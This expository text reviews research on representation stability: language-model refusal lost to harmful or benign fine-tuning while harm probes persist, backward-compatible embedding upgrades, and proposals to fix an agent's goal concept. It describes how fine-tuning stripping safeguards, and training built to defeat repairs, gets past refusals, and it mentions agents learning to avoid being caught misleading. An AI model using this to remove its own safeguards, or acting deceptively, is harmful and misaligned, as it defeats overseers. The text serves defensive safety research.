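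Leaving such inputs out means assuming the concept will extend to them correctly without new labels. The alternative is to ask people for those labels. Fraser and Wielopolski needed very few for a colour, but they note that the share of examples needing labels may grow when concepts take up more dimensions, as they do in language. Labelling is also more subjective in language. Someone must also notice that a new kind of input has appeared, which is difficult when the network models it better than the labellers do. And if the concept defines a goal, each new label decides what the goal means in a case the original definition left open.

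## Refusal in language models: the representation survives and the behaviour does not

Developers train language models to decline requests for help with crimes and other harm. To refuse, a model has to recognise that a request is harmful, and that recognition has to change its answer. After further training, a model can still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. Refusal has become the best-studied case of a representation that remains after it stops affecting behaviour.

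### A concept the output ignores

If W stays fixed in the two-unit network and only the output weights change, from (1, 1) to (0, 3), the output on q becomes 3, which meets the new target. The concept score is still 1 on both p and q, but the output on p falls from 1 to 0 because the concept no longer affects the output. This bypass doesn't need a second path to cancel the concept.

Training on q alone would raise both weights equally, to (1.5, 1.5), because both hidden values are 1 on q. The weights reach (0, 3) if the data also include p with a target of 0, which trains the network so that the concept makes no difference to its output. Examples of compliance with harmful requests have much the same effect on a language model.

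The damage is easy to repair because W still computes the score. If developers train the output weights on both q and p, keeping p's old target of 1, the weights settle at (1, 2). These weights satisfy both targets, so the new task never required the network to drop the concept.

### Looking for a region to protect

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched Llama-2-7B-chat for individual weights, which they call neurons, that matter to refusals but not to general ability. The weights they found made up about 3 percent of the model. With those weights removed, the model complied with most harmful requests but kept most of its general ability.

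They then froze the neurons most important to safety and fine-tuned the rest on harmless instructions. These are the percentages of harmful requests the model complied with afterwards:

| Share frozen | 10 training examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that freezing worked only with ten training examples and over half the neurons frozen. Even then, the model complied with nearly a quarter of the requests. They suggested that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old mechanism.

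Refusal may have no region of its own to freeze. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) examined this in five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They took the difference between each model's weights before and after alignment and treated its strongest directions as a candidate safety region. Then they fine-tuned the models on maths problems mixed with 20 percent harmful examples and removed the part of the update that lay in that region.

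Removing the candidate region's directions reduced harmful answers and maths accuracy together. If the region were specific to safety, maths accuracy should have fallen little. It fell faster than it did after removing random directions, with no extra benefit for safety. The weight changes from harmful training also overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from alignment. The candidate region seems to contain directions that matter for learning in general.

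Ponkshe and colleagues found a similar overlap in activations. The activations for two sets of harmful prompts were sometimes less alike than those for a harmful set and a set of maths problems. However, they compared the directions that hold most of the activations' energy, and a concept can be easy to read from a direction that holds very little. Suppose harmful prompts give the activations (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and harmless ones give (10, −1) and (−10, −1). Both sets have the same main direction, (1, 0), but the second number separates them perfectly. The result is therefore a bigger problem for methods that try to isolate a safety region than for monitors.

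### Refusals gone, harm still readable

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, measured the representation and the behaviour in the same models. (They are a different team from the Lee and colleagues who studied toxicity in GPT-2.) They fitted linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in six released models from four families, then fine-tuned the models on harmful examples without changing the probes.

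After 100 examples, the models refused at most 6 percent of harmful requests, whereas the originals had refused more than 90 percent. The fixed probes still usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Their AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in Duan's study, ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across 72 cases (six models, each tested at four depths in three runs). A classifier that used only the words in the prompts scored about 0.84, and the probes beat it in 67 of the 72 cases.

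A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging prompts, and the original thresholds mostly failed. In 49 of the 72 cases, the probe was right at most 60 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The scores had shifted together. For example, if harmful prompts score 1, harmless ones score 0 and the threshold is 0.5, lowering every score by 0.6 keeps the ranking perfect, but the monitor flags nothing.

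Lee and colleagues tried resetting the probe's threshold using only harmless prompts, so that about 5 percent of them would exceed it. This raised the average accuracy across the two classes from 60 to 71 percent on new prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, but made the probe less accurate in some other cases.

They also fitted probes to three base models, which had not yet had any alignment training. The probes separated the same prompts almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. Most of what the probes detect therefore comes from pretraining. Harmful fine-tuning leaves a representation of harm intact, but a model can have that representation without having learned to refuse.

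The directions tied to refusal itself are less stable. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that after fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples, harmful prompts activated Llama-3.1-8B's original refusal directions less strongly. The refusal directions they re-estimated from the fine-tuned model had rotated away from the original ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports an average deviation of 54.4 degrees in the internal directions of models fine-tuned on harmful code. These findings are compatible with Lee and colleagues' probe results, because activations can change a lot without losing the information that separates the prompts.

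### Freezing 18 of 32 layers

To find where refusal broke down, Lee and colleagues ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same tokens, then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B (layers 0 to 31), replacing activations at layer 12 restored almost no refusals, while replacing them at layer 15 raised the refusal rate to between 77 and 91 percent. This suggested that protecting the layers up to about layer 15 might preserve refusal.

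They therefore froze layers 0 to 17 and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. The model refused at most 1 percent of harmful requests, compared with 92 to 96 percent originally. The other five models, each frozen up to its own restoration point, refused at most 4 percent.

Input drift can't explain the loss of refusal, since nothing trainable came before the frozen layers. For any given text, the activations up to layer 17 were identical to the original model's, so a probe there would have given the same scores. The behaviour disappeared even though the representation in those layers was fully protected.

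Lee and colleagues then looked again for the point at which the original activations restored refusal, freezing different numbers of layers:

| Frozen layers in Llama-3.1-8B | Restoration point in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

The restoration point stayed near layer 15 while that layer could still train, then jumped to layers 27 and 28 once the freeze covered it. The unrestricted training had also changed the upper layers, but the model still refused when given the original activations at layer 15. With the lower layers frozen, training stopped refusals by changing the upper layers alone. The restoration point therefore showed where one training run had disrupted refusal, but training could also disrupt it at other layers.

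A test in the other direction supports this. When Lee and colleagues put activations from the restricted model into the original at layer 28, 30 or 31, the original stopped refusing altogether. When the activations came from a model fine-tuned on harmless data, its refusal rate was still 70 percent or more.

Training all the unfrozen weights of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result, so the failure did not depend on using adapters. Lee and colleagues also tested SPPFT, a published method that freezes a band of middle layers. On the four models for which its developers had reported bands, refusal rates were between 0 and 19 percent, which was no clear improvement on freezing an equally wide band elsewhere.

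Freezing did make the answers less harmful. A separate safety classifier judged 89 to 95 percent of OLMo-2-13B's answers unsafe after unrestricted training, but 23 to 63 percent with the lower layers frozen. Across the six models, the share of answers that counted as safe without explicitly refusing rose from 7 percent to 30 percent. Two thirds of these contained a legal or ethical warning. But about 90 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were still unsafe.

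### When freezing helped

Freezing worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. The table gives refusal rates in percent, with ranges over the runs:

| Model and training data | Nothing frozen | Lower layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 harmful examples | 0–5 | 91–96 |
| OLMo-2-7B, 25 harmful examples | 10–18 | 95–98 |
| Tulu-3-8B, 25 harmful examples | 1–5 | 21–52 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 25 harmful examples | 0–2 | 33–60 |
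| Llama-3.1-8B, 5 harmful and 95 harmless | 0–10 | 74–92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 harmful and 85 harmless | 0–2 | 8–14 |

Which layers were frozen mattered, as well as how many. With five harmful examples, freezing the top 18 layers of Llama-3.1-8B instead of the bottom 18 gave a refusal rate of only 16 to 24 percent. Freezing the bottom layers still preserved refusal with ten examples, but not with 25.

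In the mixed runs, the model with frozen layers still learned the harmless task, though slightly less well than the unrestricted model. Freezing could therefore help a company whose customers accidentally include a few harmful examples in their data, but it offers little protection against customers who add them deliberately, since they can add more.

The two OLMo models also kept many of their refusals after training on 100 harmful examples when only the last layer was trainable. OLMo-2-7B refused 66 to 73 percent of harmful requests, and OLMo-2-13B refused 90 to 96 percent. Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi refused at most 13 percent under the same condition, so in those models training the last layer alone was enough to bypass the frozen layers beneath it.

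### Losing refusals to harmless data

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the more common case of harmless new data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary instructions, both as released and after extra safety training. The extra training had reduced unsafe answers to zero, but fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples raised them to between 60 and 86 percent. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted less with safety led to fewer unsafe answers in most cases, but the rate still exceeded 50 percent.

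The training lowered Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions by about 14 percentage points, but it reduced refusals far more. Guo and colleagues traced the difference to the late layers. They used Fisher information to measure how strongly the probability of a refusal depended on each block of weights. This sensitivity fell in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the final feed-forward layer. In that same layer, the sensitivity of the probability of correct answers to science questions rose 1.2-fold.

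This measures sensitivity, not how far the weights moved. Some of the rise may result from the lost refusals, since gradients grow as a model becomes less certain of the target answer. But that would not explain the fall in the middle layers, so something specific to the late layers probably changed.

Guo and colleagues also applied the model's final readout to its activations at each layer and compared the strongest refusal word with the strongest compliance word. After fine-tuning, the refusal signal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the compliance signal grew earlier and became stronger. For example, if refusal scores 1 and compliance scores 0.5, the model refuses. Raising compliance to 1.5 makes the model comply, even though the refusal score hasn't changed.

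They also replaced the fine-tuned model's final-layer activation with the safe model's, which restored 96.9 percent of refusal's lead over compliance. They offer this as further evidence that the damage is in the late layers, but it is weaker than it appears because the final activation contains almost everything that determines the next word. Replacing it should restore the old answer wherever the damage occurred. Lee and colleagues use the same replacement as the upper limit in their tests.

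LoRA delayed the loss of refusals but did not prevent it. These are the percentages of unsafe answers after full training and after LoRA:

| Starting model | Full, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, about 10,000 safety examples | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
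| Qwen, as released | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, about 10,000 safety examples | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

LoRA's advantage was largest with 100 examples. With 5,000, every LoRA model gave unsafe answers more often, though still far less often than the fully trained models. The benchmarks measured old abilities, so they don't show whether the LoRA models had also learned less from the new data.

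### How little it takes to restore refusal

Ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to zero after training on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. Guo and colleagues also made the models begin their answers with an apology, without changing any weights. This lowered unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in the Llama model with about 10,000 safety examples, and from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in the one with 256.

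They infer that fine-tuning leaves the safety-relevant representations intact and disrupts their connection to the output. That fits the two-unit network, where restoring the output needs only a change to the output weights. But Lee and colleagues' base models suggest that pretraining may supply the representation of harm. If so, a few examples might teach refusal again even if nothing from the original safety training had survived. Giving the same ten examples to a base model would help distinguish these explanations.

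A repair also needs testing on harmless prompts. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, adding the original refusal direction back to Qwen's activations raised its refusal rate to 98 percent. But the repaired model also refused 66 percent of plainly harmless prompts, though the original model had refused none of them.

Another of their repairs removed the two strongest directions from each weight update. It worked on four models after short training, but longer training weakened it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repaired model refused 71 percent of harmful requests after three passes through the harmful data and 34 percent after eight. The repair restored no refusals when Lee and colleagues designed the training to defeat it.

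### An edit that outlived its effect

Deliberate internal changes can also lose their effect without disappearing. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to suppress their refusal direction, which lowered the average refusal rate from 90 to 6 percent. They then fine-tuned the models on general instruction data, of which roughly 0.1 percent were refusals. Fine-tuning raised the refusal rate to 61 percent and undid, on average, 69 percent of the edit's effect. Yet an average of only 0.4 percent of the suppressed direction had returned to the weights, with a maximum of 0.79 percent.

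The two-unit network can do the same. Suppose developers set the first row of W to zero, so the concept score is always 0. If the second row then becomes (1, 1), the outputs on p and q return to their original values of 1 and 2, even though the first row is still zero. An inspector who checked only the edited weights would conclude that the edit was still working.

How much of the effect survived depended on the training. Reinforcement learning undid only 2 percent of it. Glass and colleagues also edited models to give shorter answers, and on average 73 percent of that effect survived training on the same instruction data, which contained few examples that directly opposed it. But in two of the five models, most or all of the effect disappeared. Since the two kinds of training used different data and settings, we can't conclude from this experiment that reinforcement learning itself is safer.

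### Why some constraints did preserve refusal

Other experiments have kept refusal largely intact. Asif and Amiri's method, RefusalGuard, first finds a few directions associated with refusal, then freezes the original weights and trains small edits to the activations. The training loss includes a penalty on the squared length of Pδ, where δ is the edit and P projects onto those directions. The penalty doesn't apply to the part of the edit orthogonal to them.

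After training on ten harmful examples, the protected versions of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 3 percent of harmful requests, compared with 68 to 75 percent for versions trained with ordinary LoRA. The protected models scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower than the LoRA models on tests of mathematics, science and instruction-following. But ten examples is a mild test, because Lee and colleagues found that just freezing Llama-3.1-8B's lower layers also preserved refusal after training on that many.

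Peng and colleagues tested their method, which constrains weights and activations together, mainly on harmless tasks. After fine-tuning on medical questions, 46.8 percent of Llama-2-7B's answers were unsafe with ordinary training, compared with 7.2 percent with their method. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 60.7 and 15.4 percent.

Peng and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both tested SPPFT on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, but they used different training data, which explains part of the contrast in their results. When Peng and colleagues trained the model on three harmless tasks, SPPFT cut unsafe answers from 52.5 to 24.5 percent. Lee and colleagues trained it on 100 harmful examples, and 81 to 90 percent of its answers were unsafe despite SPPFT.

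The joint constraint seems to protect more than freezing does. When half of the training data were harmful, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 82 percent of the time with no protection, 65 percent with SPPFT and 31 percent with the joint constraint. This is probably because the joint constraint checks the model's internal response to harmful prompts throughout training, whereas freezing protects certain layers but doesn't restrict how the other layers learn to use their output.

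To measure success, Peng and colleagues counted answers that a classifier judged unsafe, while Lee and colleagues mainly counted explicit refusals. In Lee and colleagues' data, the two measures differed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers, mostly because an answer was safe but not a refusal. The joint constraint might look less successful if judged by refusals alone.

Lee and colleagues also designed training to get around the defences they studied. The tests of RefusalGuard and the joint constraint did not include such training, so they provide better evidence about accidental damage than about deliberate attempts to bypass the defences.

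## Embedding spaces kept compatible when the model is replaced

Most of the methods so far protect a representation in a network that keeps many of its old weights. Companies that run image search or face recognition often replace the whole network, so there are no old weights to freeze or to penalise changes to. They still need the new network's activations to match those the old one produced, perhaps years earlier.

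Face recognition systems turn each photograph into a vector called an embedding. To identify a face, they compute its embedding and look for the closest ones in a stored collection, called the gallery, which may cover billions of photographs. After an upgrade, developers can run every old photograph through the new model, a process called backfilling. This takes a lot of computation, and it is impossible if privacy rules have made them delete the originals.

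Without backfilling, switching to a better model can make the system useless. Suppose the gallery stores the two-unit network's hidden values for the inputs p and (0, 1), which are (1, 0) and (0, 1) respectively. A retrained network might compute the same two features in swapped positions. It separates the two inputs as well as before, but its vector for p is now (0, 1), which exactly matches the vector stored for the other input.

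### Training the new model to suit the old classifier

In *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020) set out what compatibility requires. If d is the distance between two vectors, then for any two images x and y:

d(new(x), old(y)) ≤ d(old(x), old(y)) if they belong to the same class

d(new(x), old(y)) ≥ d(old(x), old(y)) if they belong to different classes

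In face recognition, each person is a class. Taken literally, the first line rules out any change to the vectors. Every image is in the same class as itself, and its old vector is at distance zero from itself, so its new vector must be identical to the old one. In practice, Shen and colleagues use a looser test. A new model passes if it searches the old gallery more accurately than the old model did.

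Their method, backward-compatible training (BCT), adds one term to the loss:

L = L(new classifier, new model) + λ L(old classifier, new model)

The old classifier has one direction for each person in the old training data, and assigns a vector to the person whose direction fits it best. Its weights stay frozen, so training can reduce the second term of the loss only by making the new model's vectors fit the old directions. The stored vectors cluster around those same directions, so the new vectors end up near the stored vectors for the same person. If a person appears only in the new training data, developers can average the old model's vectors for that person's photographs and use the average as the missing direction.

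BCT leaves individual vectors free to move. Suppose a person's direction is (1, 0), and the old model mapped two poor photographs of that person to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is only 0.28. If the new model maps the second photograph to (1, 0), its similarity to the first photograph's stored vector rises to 0.8. Its similarity to its own stored vector falls from 1 to 0.8, and its score along the person's direction rises from 0.8 to 1. BCT therefore preserves comparisons between classes, but not the exact score that activation anchoring is meant to keep fixed.

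Shen and colleagues trained an old model on half the people in a collection of celebrity photographs and new models on all of them. The table shows how often each model found the right person in a separate test, in percent, with the threshold set to allow 1 percent false matches:

| Model used for the search | Old gallery | Gallery backfilled with the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 59.3 | – |
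| New model, unconstrained | 0.0 | 76.9 |
| New model, penalised for moving each vector | 0.5 | – |
| New model, BCT on the old people | 67.2 | 73.9 |
| New model, BCT with averaged directions for new people | 70.7 | 74.4 |

With the old gallery, the best BCT model achieved 11.4 points of the possible 17.5-point improvement, or 65 percent. Compatibility reduced accuracy by 2.5 points once developers had backfilled the gallery. On a pedestrian-recognition test, the reduction was only 0.2 points, but the old gallery gained just 12 percent of the possible improvement.

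Penalising the distance between each image's old and new vectors failed almost completely. If the new vectors had matched the old ones exactly, the score would have been 59.3 percent, so training must have ended far from an exact match. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, found the same failure and suggest it happens because the penalty pulls a new vector towards the same image's old vector but doesn't push it away from the vectors for images of other people, which may be almost as close.

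BCT also failed after some design changes. When the new model used a different kind of classification loss from the old one, accuracy on the old gallery fell from 54.2 to 45.5 percent. Setting negative values in the new vectors to zero lowered it from 59.3 to 17.7 percent, probably because the new vectors could no longer match the negative values in the old ones.

### Fixing the classifier before the first model

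Errors can accumulate when developers match each model only to the one before it. Shen and colleagues trained three models in a chain, on 25, 50 and 100 percent of the data. The second model found 39.0 percent of people in the first model's gallery. The third model, though better overall, found only 36.1 percent there. Both still did better than the first model, which found 22.6 percent.

*CoReS* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2021) avoids the chain by choosing the classifier's directions before training and never changing them. The directions point to the corners of a simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle in two dimensions or a regular tetrahedron in three. This is a systematic version of placing a concept at a chosen direction.

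An ordinary classifier shifts the directions of its existing classes when new classes are added. Two classes are best separated when their directions are 180 degrees apart, and three when they are 120 degrees apart. If the first two classes share the adjustment equally, each turns by 30 degrees. CoReS would use all three directions from the start, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and leave the third unassigned until its class arrives. During training, the unassigned direction counts as a wrong answer for every image, which keeps the existing classes out of the space reserved for the new one.

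CoReS and BCT were tested on face-recognition models upgraded up to nine times, each time with more people added to the training data. A pair of models counted as compatible if the newer model searched the older model's gallery more accurately than the older model did, by however little. With CoReS, every pair was compatible through four upgrades. After nine, 26 of the 45 pairs were compatible, compared with 4 for BCT. Average accuracy was about the same for both methods.

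These counts don't measure the size of the improvement. In one upgrade tested on faces, CoReS scored 90 percent with the old model, 91 percent when new vectors were compared against old ones, and 92 percent with the new model alone. A new model can also pass a test based on average accuracy while getting worse at recognising particular people.

CoReS retrained each model from scratch on all the old and new data. In nine upgrades on small photographs, 51 percent of pairs of models were compatible when every model started from the same random weights, but only 38 percent were when each model started from the previous one's weights.

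### Why fixed directions help

The same group later asked when fixed directions guarantee compatibility. In *Stationary Representations*, Biondi, Pernici and colleagues (2024) could prove only the requirement for images of the same class. Their sequel, *A Stationary (and Therefore Compatible) Representation is All You Need* (Biondi, Pernici and colleagues, 2026), measures angles instead of straight-line distance and shows that both requirements hold on average. In *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) identify two conditions on the class directions, which must stay aligned across upgrades and be more than 90 degrees apart. Both results assume that each class's vectors cluster more tightly around its direction after every upgrade.

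A short calculation shows why. Suppose the average of a class's vectors has length 0.6 in the old model and 0.8 in the new one, because the new vectors are less spread out. The average similarity between two random images is the product of these lengths and the cosine of the angle between their class directions:

| Angle between class directions | Old query, old gallery | New query, old gallery |
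|---|---|---|
| 0° (same class) | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 120° | −0.18 | −0.24 |
| 60° | 0.18 | 0.24 |

Images of the same class become more similar, as they should. Images of different classes become less similar at 120 degrees but more similar at 60 degrees. The guarantee would fail for any class that an upgrade made more spread out.

### Longer sequences and better models

The 2026 sequel by Biondi and colleagues also deals with fine-tuning, where the network sees mainly new data. Its method keeps 20 old images per class and adds a loss that pulls each image's new vector towards its previous one and away from those of other images. On three image collections, 49 to 77 percent of pairs were compatible after 30 updates, compared with 2 to 14 percent for the best method without a simplex.

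They then replaced the fine-tuned model twice with better ones, trained from scratch on more classes. 95 percent of model pairs were compatible in a sequence of seven models, and 65 percent in a sequence of 31. Methods without a simplex stayed at or below 1 percent. The replacements had to be trained against the same fixed corners of the simplex, so the method does not work with models trained without them. After one update on bird photographs, its average accuracy was 41.6 percent, lower than the 46.8 percent for plain fine-tuning with stored images.

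Ricci and colleagues remove the need for an agreement by using the classifier's outputs as the embedding. Each number then stands for one named class, so models trained separately on the same list of classes already share a set of axes. When the list grows, a fixed formula corrects the shift in the old directions. They compared one version based on the model's probabilities and another based on its raw class scores with earlier methods. The average accuracy here covers every combination of newer queries and older galleries, as well as each model alone:

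| Method | Compatible pairs, 5 models (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Compatible pairs, 50 models (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 0 | 31.0 | 1 | 15.8 |
| CoReS | 0 | 29.6 | 11 | 23.5 |
| Class probabilities | 90 | 26.0 | 39 | 19.4 |
| Raw class scores | 70 | 30.4 | 36 | 22.7 |

With five models, CoReS did much worse here than in its original tests, where 90 percent of pairs were compatible on the same training images. The new test used a different task and gave each model different starting weights, so the results depend a good deal on the setup. With 50 models, most pairs were incompatible even under the best method.

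Probabilities were more stable than raw scores but carried less detail. Ricci and colleagues tested both versions on photographs of places, using five public models all trained on the ImageNet classes. Nine of the ten model pairs were compatible with probabilities, compared with only two with raw scores, but average accuracy was lower with probabilities, at 15.9 percent versus 21.4 percent.

### How much of an upgrade reaches old data

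Wang, Qin and Zhang (2026), in *RELAY*, studied systems that find pictures from written descriptions, with one encoder for the text and another for the pictures. They first train the new text encoder to search the old picture vectors. They then freeze it and train the new picture encoder to match it. Finally, once the gallery has all-new vectors, they can refine the text encoder. The table shows how often the top result was the right picture, in percent, in three upgrades involving CLIP and Qwen models with 2 or 8 billion weights:

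| Upgrade | Old system | New text encoder, old pictures | Compatible new system | Unconstrained new system | Share of gain reaching old pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, trained further | 61.1 | 71.3 | 73.5 | 74.0 | 79 |
| Qwen 2B to Qwen 8B | 61.1 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 60 |
| CLIP to Qwen 2B | 50.1 | 59.7 | 72.2 | 73.2 | 42 |

Compatibility training lowered final accuracy by at most one percentage point. Accuracy on the old pictures rose by 9 to 10 points in each upgrade, but this was a smaller share of the improvement when the new model differed more from the old one. Wang and colleagues ran each upgrade once, so small differences may be due to chance. The effect of how much the models differed was clearer without compatibility training, when the further-trained Qwen model scored 67.5 percent on the old pictures and the other two scored below 0.1 percent.

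The old vectors set part of this limit. If the old model gave two different pictures the same vector, no new query or conversion of the vectors can tell them apart. Developers can convert the old vectors to suit the new model, but *PoTAS* (2026) points out that they must convert the whole gallery before the new model can answer queries. In the upgrade from CLIP, the best conversion method that Wang and colleagues tested reached 61.0 percent, hardly better than adapting the text encoder and 12 points below the unconstrained system.

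Different training data can also make an upgrade harder. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on the old gallery fell from 68.8 to 67.5 percent when they trained a new face model on entirely different people from the old one. With new photographs of the same people, accuracy rose from 69.9 to 71.4 percent. Accuracy also fell, from 69.9 to 67.7 percent, when they trained a larger network on exactly the same data as the old one, although they describe the case with different people as the only failure.

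Retrieval can fail on a partly backfilled gallery even when it works well before backfilling starts and after it finishes. In the CLIP upgrade, Wang and colleagues adapted an earlier method called BT², which scored 61.3 percent on the old gallery and 72.3 percent after full backfilling. With a tenth of the gallery backfilled, it scored 13.8 percent. The new vectors generally produced higher similarity scores, so irrelevant pictures with new vectors outranked relevant pictures with old ones. Converting each version's similarity scores to a common scale raised the result to 61.4 percent without changing any vector.

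Developers who re-encode everything with a new model may still be able to reuse the old search index, a web of links between neighbouring vectors that speeds up searches. In *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one model's text vectors into indexes built for four others. Searches using the unchanged links found between 75.5 and 99.4 percent of the nearest neighbours, depending on the old model, compared with 99.8 percent for a fresh index. Some model changes therefore keep most neighbours together even though the vectors are new.

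### Using the same idea for a monitor

The frozen classifier in BCT is a readout, so developers could use a monitor's probe the same way. While training a new model, they would apply the old probe to the new model's activations and penalise the probe's mistakes on labelled examples. Like the human labels in Fraser and Wielopolski's method, these labels could correct the old model's mistakes. The probe's scores could still shift as long as its classifications were correct, so developers would have to recheck the monitor's threshold after each upgrade.

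A live monitor would not be limited by old galleries, because it scores activations that the new model has just computed. It would still need labelled examples of new kinds of harmful request, unless the model represents those requests like familiar ones.

A search system compares its embeddings directly, so no later layer can bypass them, as one could in a language model trained this way.

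## Proposals to fix a goal concept while an agent's world model learns

Some AI safety researchers have proposed choosing an AI's goal from the concepts it has already learned and letting its world model go on learning. This is riskier than using a concept in a monitor. A monitor with a slightly wrong concept flags the wrong things, and people can correct it. An agent with the concept as its goal looks for situations that score as highly as possible, so a small error can decide what it does. These proposals concern systems that do not exist yet, and the case for and against them is mostly argument, with one small calculation and some indirect evidence from today's networks.

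### Pointing a search at one of the AI's own concepts

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes to "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that an AI will learn concepts much like human ones, including one that would make a good goal, such as what the user intends. He also assumes that it will plan with a general-purpose search, a process that can take any goal and look for ways to achieve it. Developers would use interpretability tools, which reveal what the parts of a network do, to find the concept and the search, and then rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal.

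Wentworth thinks developers would probably have to write the goal in the AI's internal language, because the AI may not have a single ready-made concept for it. He guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He also expects developers to repeat the rewiring regularly during training, starting when the search is only partly formed, so that the AI doesn't become misaligned before they intervene. The proposal therefore relies on finding the concept again whenever the network changes, much as developers might refit a probe, rather than on keeping the concept fixed.

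If it worked, the method would solve the inner alignment problem, in which training rewards one goal but the network learns to pursue another. Developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

A commenter objected that a fast search depends on shortcuts that suit only one goal. Stockfish, a chess program, saves time by estimating whether a move is likely to win the game. If someone changed its goal to collecting as many pawns as possible, those estimates would no longer help. Wentworth answered a similar objection by saying that a search can work out its own shortcuts. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He also pointed out that people can pursue almost any task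 their job requires.

The critic he was answering accepted that the method might work on an AI built this way, but expected trained systems to be more specialised. If they are, old habits could determine which plans the search considers, and so bypass the new goal. Both sides argued from examples like these, without measurements of trained networks.

### Giving one concept a high value

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical future AI that learns like the brain, proposed a related plan in 2023. He called it a plan for "mediocre alignment" because he could not say whether it would lead to a good future.

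His agent keeps its beliefs and desires in separate parts. The world model holds the beliefs. A value function scores how appealing each thought or plan is, and normally learns these scores from a reward signal. Developers would find the concept "human flourishing" in the world model and give it a very high value. They would then stop the value function from learning, or at least prevent any other concept from gaining a comparable value.

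Suppose human flourishing has a value of 10 and everything else has 0. A plan that activates the concept at a strength of 0.8 is then worth 8, and one that activates it at 0.3 is worth 3. Charging the agent's battery has no value in itself, but a plan to charge it and then help people does have value.

Finding the concept may be harder than setting its value. Developers could look for neurons that become active when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but these might represent a person saying the words rather than the concept itself. Byrnes proposes further interpretability work to distinguish the two.

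The agent might also redefine human flourishing as something easier to achieve. Byrnes argues that it would judge any plan to do so by its current values, and by those values the plan would achieve nothing. This is a good argument that the agent won't redefine the concept deliberately, but learning can also change the concept as a side effect.

### When desires stop learning

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, asks more generally when learning should stop changing an agent's desires. He distinguishes this from learning about the world. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only what a person believes, while enjoying a new activity changes what they want. Byrnes argues that an agent must keep updating its world model to get anything important done, so developers can't switch that off. They may be able to stop its desires from updating, at least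 for certain desires or in certain situations. This could make the agent less capable if it relies heavily on learned habits, but he thinks developers could let it keep acquiring weak desires for useful habits.

The reason to stop is that desires otherwise come to match the reward signal ever more closely, including its mistakes, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting. For example, if human approval is part of the reward, a capable agent could learn to get approval by force. Stopping too soon, which he calls under-sculpting, avoids this danger but creates others.

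One problem is path-dependence. An agent keeps whatever desires it has when the learning stops, and these may depend on chance or the order in which it learned things. Byrnes expects this mainly when the agent itself prevents its desires from changing, just as he avoids cigarettes for fear of getting addicted. An agent could protect bad desires this way as well as good ones.

Choosing the right moment to stop is also difficult. In ordinary machine learning, stopping early often helps because a network tends to learn the broad pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that an agent would likewise learn good desires before bad ones. He expects it to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since people visibly react when they catch it, so stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

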